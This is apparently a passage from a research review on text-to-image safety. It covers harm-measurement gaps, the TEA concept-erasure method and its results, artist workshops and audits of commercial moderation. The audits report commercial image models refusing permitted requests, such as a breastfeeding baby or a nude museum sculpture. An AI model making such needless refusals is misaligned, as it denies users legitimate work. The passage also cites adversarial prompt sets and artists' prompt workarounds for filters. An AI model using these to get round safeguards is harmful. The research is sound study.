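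About 90% of the measures concern four of the 11 principles in the review: fairness (46.4%), transparency (21.1%), privacy (14.2%) and trust (10.6%). Most examine the model (57.3%) or its output (42.6%). Only 25.4% examine how people interact with the output, and 16.2% examine the data. A measure can count towards more than one principle or part of the system, so the shares overlap.

| Harm | Measures | Main hazards | Gaps |
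|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | 231 (29.2%) | Exposure of private data, undue influence on users, offensive content | Nothing on technology-facilitated violence |
| Societal | 205 (25.9%) | Users cannot understand the system; high energy use | Nothing on cultural, political or wider economic harms |
| Allocative | 198 (25.0%) | Some groups receive fewer benefits or suffer more errors | Few measures of people's interaction with outputs |
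| Representational | 104 (13.1%) | Groups missing from data or outputs; learned stereotypes | Nothing on people's interaction with outputs |
| Quality-of-service | 53 (6.7%) | The system works less well for some groups | Only five measures of people's interaction with outputs |

The totals for interpersonal and societal harm overstate coverage. Privacy measures account for 107 of the 231 interpersonal measures, and transparency measures account for 139 of the 205 societal ones. Many of the transparency measures test how well people can understand a model's decisions. Neither group would help much in detecting whether an image generator produces sexual pictures of real people or presents one culture's weddings as the standard.

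Tests for technology-facilitated violence may exist even though the review found no measures for it. The review included only papers that mentioned one of the 11 principles, so it may have missed work on content filters that uses other terms. The figures for each type of harm also depend on how each paper described its own measure. The same comparison of error rates could count as a measure of allocative harm in a paper about loans and of quality-of-service harm in one about speech recognition.

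Only 213 measures (26.9%) had an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of those papers discussed where to set a threshold. Under one common rule of thumb, a disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's. The filter that Hao and colleagues tested has a gender gap but would easily pass if this rule were applied to the images that get through, because it let feminine-presenting images through 98% as often as masculine-presenting ones.

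Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users later experienced. Only a few of the papers, all on environmental harm, discussed how to use their measures for long-term monitoring. This is a serious gap for generative models because developers update them often, and a threshold that suits one version may not suit the next.

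### Testing the whole product

The review mainly covers systems built for a particular application. General-purpose models will probably be harder to evaluate, according to the review, because people use them in more varied and less predictable ways. Several organisations may also supply parts of the same product. One might train the image model, another provide the filters and a third run the website, and each could report good results for its own part.

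Those results would not show how the parts work together. Suppose the prompt filter and the output filter each miss 10% of harmful content, and the model draws whatever it receives. If their errors are unrelated, about 1% of harmful requests will produce a harmful picture that reaches the user. If both filters miss the same things, perhaps because they learned from similar examples, the figure could be as high as 10%. To find out, someone has to send harmful requests through the finished product and count the harmful pictures that reach the user.

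The same test should include harmless requests, since each filter may block different ones. If two filters would each wrongly block 5% of them on their own, between 5% and 10% of harmless requests will fail. The tester should compare these rates across languages and social groups, and repeat the test whenever a team changes the model or a filter. STPA can help determine who should receive the results and who has the authority to act on them.

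## Removing content from the model, and artists' objections to restrictions

Filters such as keyword lists and image classifiers do not change what a model can produce. In *TEA* (2026), Alireza Farashah, Zhuan Shi, Rostamzadeh and Golnoosh Farnadi, of Mila, McGill University and Google Research, argue that these filters therefore leave the cause of unsafe images in place. They propose a form of concept erasure called Text Encoder Alignment (TEA), which changes the model itself, one of the three places for moderation that Hao and colleagues describe.

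### How Text Encoder Alignment works

In a text-to-image model, a text encoder turns each token (a word or part of a word) in the prompt into a list of numbers called a representation. A generator then produces a picture from these representations. TEA retrains the encoder but not the generator.

To erase nudity, the team had a language model write 50 prompts that asked for it and five harmless "anchor" prompts for each, making 250 pairs. An anchor keeps the rest of the scene. For example, a prompt for a topless woman in a garden goes with one for a woman in a summer dress in a garden. Training alternates between two steps:

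1. The team updates a small classifier, the discriminator, to get better at telling whether a token's representation came from a nudity prompt or an anchor.
2. They update the encoder so that the discriminator mistakes nudity prompts for anchors.

The second step uses two penalties:

encoder loss = *a* × adversarial loss + *b* × preservation loss

The adversarial loss is high while the discriminator can still recognise nudity prompts. The preservation loss is high if the anchors' representations have moved from their original values. Without the preservation loss, training could also spoil harmless prompts.

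For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the team set *a* to 0.5 and *b* to 1. Raising *b* to 2 slightly improved ordinary images but increased the share of adversarial prompts that still produced nudity from 1.1% to 5.0%. A developer therefore has to choose how much image quality to give up for stronger erasure.

The method aligns every token, including harmless words such as "garden", because the encoder mixes information between tokens. When the team aligned only the words that expressed the concept, 11.8% of adversarial prompts still produced nudity.

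### The risk bound

Farashah and colleagues motivate the design with an upper limit on the risk that remains after training:

risk(concept prompts) ≤ risk(harmless prompts) + ½ *d*

Risk is the probability that a prompt of that kind produces an image containing the concept. The first term on the right is how often the altered model produces nudity for harmless prompts. It should be near zero from the start, and the preservation loss helps keep it there.

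The second term measures how well a classifier can separate the two kinds of representation. It is the share of concept prompts that a classifier flags minus the share of harmless prompts it flags, using whichever classifier in a chosen class makes this difference largest. If harmless prompts produce nudity 1% of the time, and the best classifier flags 30% of concept prompts and 5% of harmless ones, then concept prompts can produce nudity at most 26% of the time.

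The bound holds because the generator has not changed, so each representation still has a fixed probability of leading to a nude image. A classifier could sort representations by whether that probability exceeds some threshold. If no classifier can separate the two kinds of prompt, this one cannot either, so both kinds must produce nudity about equally often. The first term is needed because an encoder that made every harmless prompt produce nudity would also make the two kinds inseparable.

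The bound covers the average risk over a given population of prompts, so it does not guarantee resistance to an attacker, who can write prompts unlike any in that population. The discriminator is also a small network that examines one token at a time, so a more powerful classifier might distinguish the two kinds of prompt when it cannot. The team found that a simple linear classifier separated them less easily after training, but the main evidence for the method is its performance in tests.

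### Erasure, image quality and cost

The team tested TEA on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 with three published sets of adversarial prompts, and used an automatic detector to check the resulting images for exposed body parts. They also measured image quality on 5,000 captions of ordinary scenes, using two scores. FID measures how much the images differ statistically from a reference set (lower is better), and the CLIP score measures how well they match their prompts (higher is better).

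| Model | Method | Adversarial prompts that produced nudity | FID | CLIP score | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | None | 92.58% | – | 31.45 | – |
| | AdvUnlearn | 1.38% | 14.37 | 29.17 | 15 hours |
| | DES | 1.18% | 14.08 | 30.48 | 90 seconds |
| | TEA | 1.14% | 13.96 | 30.72 | 5 seconds |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | None | 42.79% | – | 32.25 | – |
| | SAFREE | 25.10% | 9.80 | 31.88 | No training |
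| | DES | 24.86% | 8.87 | 32.12 | Not given |
| | TEA | 7.49% | 11.03 | 31.13 | Not given |

AdvUnlearn and DES are earlier methods that also alter the text encoder, while SAFREE intervenes each time the model runs. On the older model, TEA leads DES by only 0.04 percentage points, and DES did better on one of the three prompt sets. TEA's clearest advantage there is that it needs fewer resources. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, TEA removed far more nudity than the other two methods but had the worst image scores.

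The team then moved the encoders they had trained for Stable Diffusion 3.5 into FLUX.1-dev, a model from outside the Stable Diffusion family. Without further training, the average rate of detected nudity fell from 66.2% to 24.5%. Some of the remaining detections were mistakes, because the detector flagged the bare shoulders or midriffs of clothed people. Averaged over the three sets, a second model, which classifies the whole image, rated about 26% of the images unsafe before erasure and 6% after.

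TEA also resisted attackers who could inspect the model's weights, but the team did not test attackers who change them, such as by retraining the model on the erased concept. The generator can still produce nudity, so the protection lasts only as long as the altered encoder stays in place.

### Effects on other pictures and on social groups

Erasing one concept can change others. After the team erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4, pictures in that style changed by 0.40 on a scale of perceptual difference and pictures in other artists' styles by 0.18. After they erased ten celebrities, a face recogniser recognised them in fewer than 1% of the images meant to show them. Its accuracy on images of 100 other celebrities fell from 89.8% to 82.6%.

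*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that erasing "car" did not erase "red car", while erasing "red car" affected pictures of a red bus. The usual measures missed these side effects, so a good average score on ordinary captions does not rule out damage to particular subjects.

Farashah and colleagues do not test whether erasure alters harmless pictures of some social groups more than others. In their closest test, on 4,703 real user prompts, TEA cut detections of exposed body parts by more than 99%. Male nudity fell to about the same level as female nudity, even though most of the training prompts described women. The erasure therefore works for both, but its side effects could still be unequal. For example, training mostly on prompts about women might alter pictures of female swimmers more than male ones. A developer could check by generating the same harmless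 scenes before and after erasure and comparing the changes across groups.

*CE-SDWV* (2025), which presents another erasure method, warns that erasure may suppress legitimate art and affect some groups disproportionately. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) notes that someone could deliberately erase concepts associated with a demographic group or a religion.

### The artist workshops

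Some artists object even to developers' well-intentioned restrictions. In *Generative AI in Creative Practice*, Shelby, Rismani and Rostamzadeh (2024) report on three online workshops with 15 artists from ten countries. These are probably the same workshops that informed their failure analysis. Recruitment began in October 2022, just after OpenAI opened its image generator DALL-E 2 to the public. The workshops covered the artists' creative process, possible harms, and ways to reduce those harms.

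The researchers looked for "folk theories", the beliefs people form to explain a technology and decide how to deal with it. Their method section mentions eleven theories, but the findings list ten:

| Subject | Theory |
|---|---|
| Use | Text-to-image models are an artistic medium with properties of their own |
| | They are an everyday tool for trying out ideas and explaining them to collaborators |
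| | They widen access to creative expression and make new forms of it possible |
| | True creativity means going beyond what a model does by default |
| Harm | Removing failures, glitches and bugs harms the medium |
| | Limiting models' functions and release harms creative practice |
| | Harm depends on context and falls unequally |
| Harm reduction | Transparency helps artists and tells others which uses are appropriate |
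| | Giving artists more control over a model's settings protects the medium |
| | Artists, developers and moderators should share responsibility |

The first theory of harm comes from treating the model as a medium. One British artist made videos about the instability of the world and found that a model's blurry, smudged output suited the subject better than crisp film. A developer would normally treat that blur as a fault. An artist from India feared that limits would turn models into "stencils as opposed to pencils".

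The second theory concerns deliberate restrictions, including safety classifiers, lists of blocked words and changes to the training data. Many of the artists understood why developers restrict models for general audiences. But they argued that critical art often depicts social harms in order to change them, and they objected to developers alone deciding what a model may show.

The artists thought models could cause harm. A stereotyped picture can expose a bias when used in a critical artwork and reinforce it elsewhere. A Polish filmmaker expected some film crew to lose work. All the artists wanted meaningful consent for the use of artists' images in training, and one from France worried that imitations would dilute an artist's style. The same artist described someone who had trained a model on pictures of a fellow artist and generated photorealistic images of him doing things he had never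 done. He disliked having no control over the images.

To reduce harm, the artists wanted developers to explain what a model leaves out and which cultural assumptions it contains. They differed over how much control they needed. One British artist wanted to be able to switch off every guardrail, while the French artist wanted finer control within guardrails that would still exclude pornography. An artist from India accepted that more control would bring more responsibility for the results. Others put some of the responsibility on developers, including a Kenyan artist who had found badly labelled pictures of Maasai people in LAION-5B, a large public image dataset.

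Shelby and colleagues recruited only artists who had already used text-to-image models, through Google Arts & Culture and participants' own contacts. They acknowledge that these artists probably view the technology more favourably than others do. They also describe the artists' visions of the future as self-interested and say full control may not be feasible.

*I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) reports different views. Its researchers interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States in 2024. They had invited people with positive or negative attitudes to generative AI, but the participants' attitudes were negative. Neither study's sample represents artists in general, but these interviews make it hard to treat a wish for fewer guardrails as artists' main concern.

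### Artists who need accuracy

Glitches that interest one artist can exclude another. For *Painting with Cameras and Drawing with Text* (2024), Cynthia Bennett, Renee Shelby, Rostamzadeh and Shaun Kane interviewed ten disabled people in the United States about their creative work and their use of AI. Bennett and Shelby contributed equally to the research.

One participant, Danielle Montour, is blind and asked chatbots to draw a dog from geometric shapes. An embosser printed the file as raised dots, and the colours determined their height. Montour enjoyed experimenting but also needed a usable file and an accurate description of it. Bennett and colleagues point out that this need for accuracy can conflict with the strangeness that other artists value. A setting that lets users choose between accuracy and strangeness would serve both groups better than a single default.

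The interviews also show what artists may need in order to control a model. The artist M Eilo, who has a memory disability, trained a model to recognise pages of personal notebooks and bring up related video diaries. Eilo could not physically travel to take many photographs, so the model was trained on synthetic images. A software developer helped, which is support that few artists have. Another participant, Sheri Lawson, would let developers train on some of her pictures but not on those with personal value. The sample was small and mostly white and female, and the study did not test content moderation.

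### Over-restriction in commercial models

Tests of commercial products support the workshop artists' complaint about limits. Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024), in *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, gave five models 161 prompts about people and potentially stigmatised subjects. The products restricted 24.17% of the 805 attempts.

Four of the five models refused to generate images of a breastfeeding baby, and four refused to generate a pole dancer, but none refused to generate a mafia boss. All five rejected any prompt containing the word "nude", even one for museum visitors looking at a nude sculpture. Prompts for famous nude paintings sometimes worked without that word, which suggests the input filters matched keywords. Some restrictions had no clear basis in the companies' published rules.

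The researchers chose subjects likely to trigger restrictions, so the 24% figure does not describe ordinary use. They also did not repeat the prompts to see how much the results varied. *OVERT* allows a broader test, with 4,600 harmless prompts and 1,785 unsafe ones in nine categories. The products in the 2024 audit have since changed, but the 2026 results for Nano Banana 2 show that needless refusals continue.

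*Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), a study of queer artists, criticises the moderation in OpenAI's GPT-4 and DALL-E 3 for enforcing a conservative idea of safety about bodies, sex and radical politics. It accepts that systems must block highly harmful content, such as private information, but proposes letting users opt in to less moderation of sexual or violent images.

Artists can also struggle to get an ordinary picture even when a model does not refuse their prompt. De Groote and Riccio (2026), in *Artists' Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation*, watched ten artists use Stable Diffusion 3 to depict people or scenes they expected it to misrepresent. One asked for a gay man and kept getting bare, muscular bodies, even after specifying that the man was fully clothed. The artist got a clothed figure only after adding winter and mountains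 to the prompt. In the taxonomy's terms, the stereotype is a representational harm and the extra work is a quality-of-service harm.

Correcting one stereotype sometimes seemed to produce another. When one artist asked for a tired café owner, the model produced a smiling, posed woman if the prompt specified "blonde", but unsmiling women at work if it specified "Gambian" or "Latin American". Each artist made at most ten images, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The effect on the artists' choices is clearer. One artist avoided naming a religious figure because they feared the model would produce a disrespectful caricature. De Groote and Riccio call this self-censorship, which would not show up in a count of refused prompts.

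### Erasure and artists' control

Rostamzadeh co-wrote both the erasure paper and the artist study, but neither compares erasure with what the artists wanted, so the comparison here is this report's own. Erasure removes a capacity for every user of the altered model. The developer decides to remove it before anyone writes a prompt, without knowing whether a user wants a nude to make an artwork, illustrate a medical leaflet or humiliate a former partner. The artists wanted to make more of these decisions themselves, in context, and some accepted responsibility for the result.

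How much removing content conflicts with artists' objections depends on what the developer removes. Removing all nudity would stop some artists from making legitimate work. Removing a living artist's style at that artist's request would address the workshop participants' concern about imitation, and removing a person's likeness could prevent the kind of fake pictures one participant described. Removing nudity might also have helped the artist who could not get the model to generate an image of a clothed gay man, although it would not have fixed the underlying stereotype.

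TEA could also make erasure optional for some users. Because it leaves the generator unchanged, a company running a model on its own servers could keep both the original and altered encoders, use the altered one by default, and offer the original to adults who opt in. That would give artists some of the control they want, provided the company could verify users' ages and act against abuse. But a user who opts in cannot consent for the person in the picture, so sexual images of real people would still need a separate safeguard.
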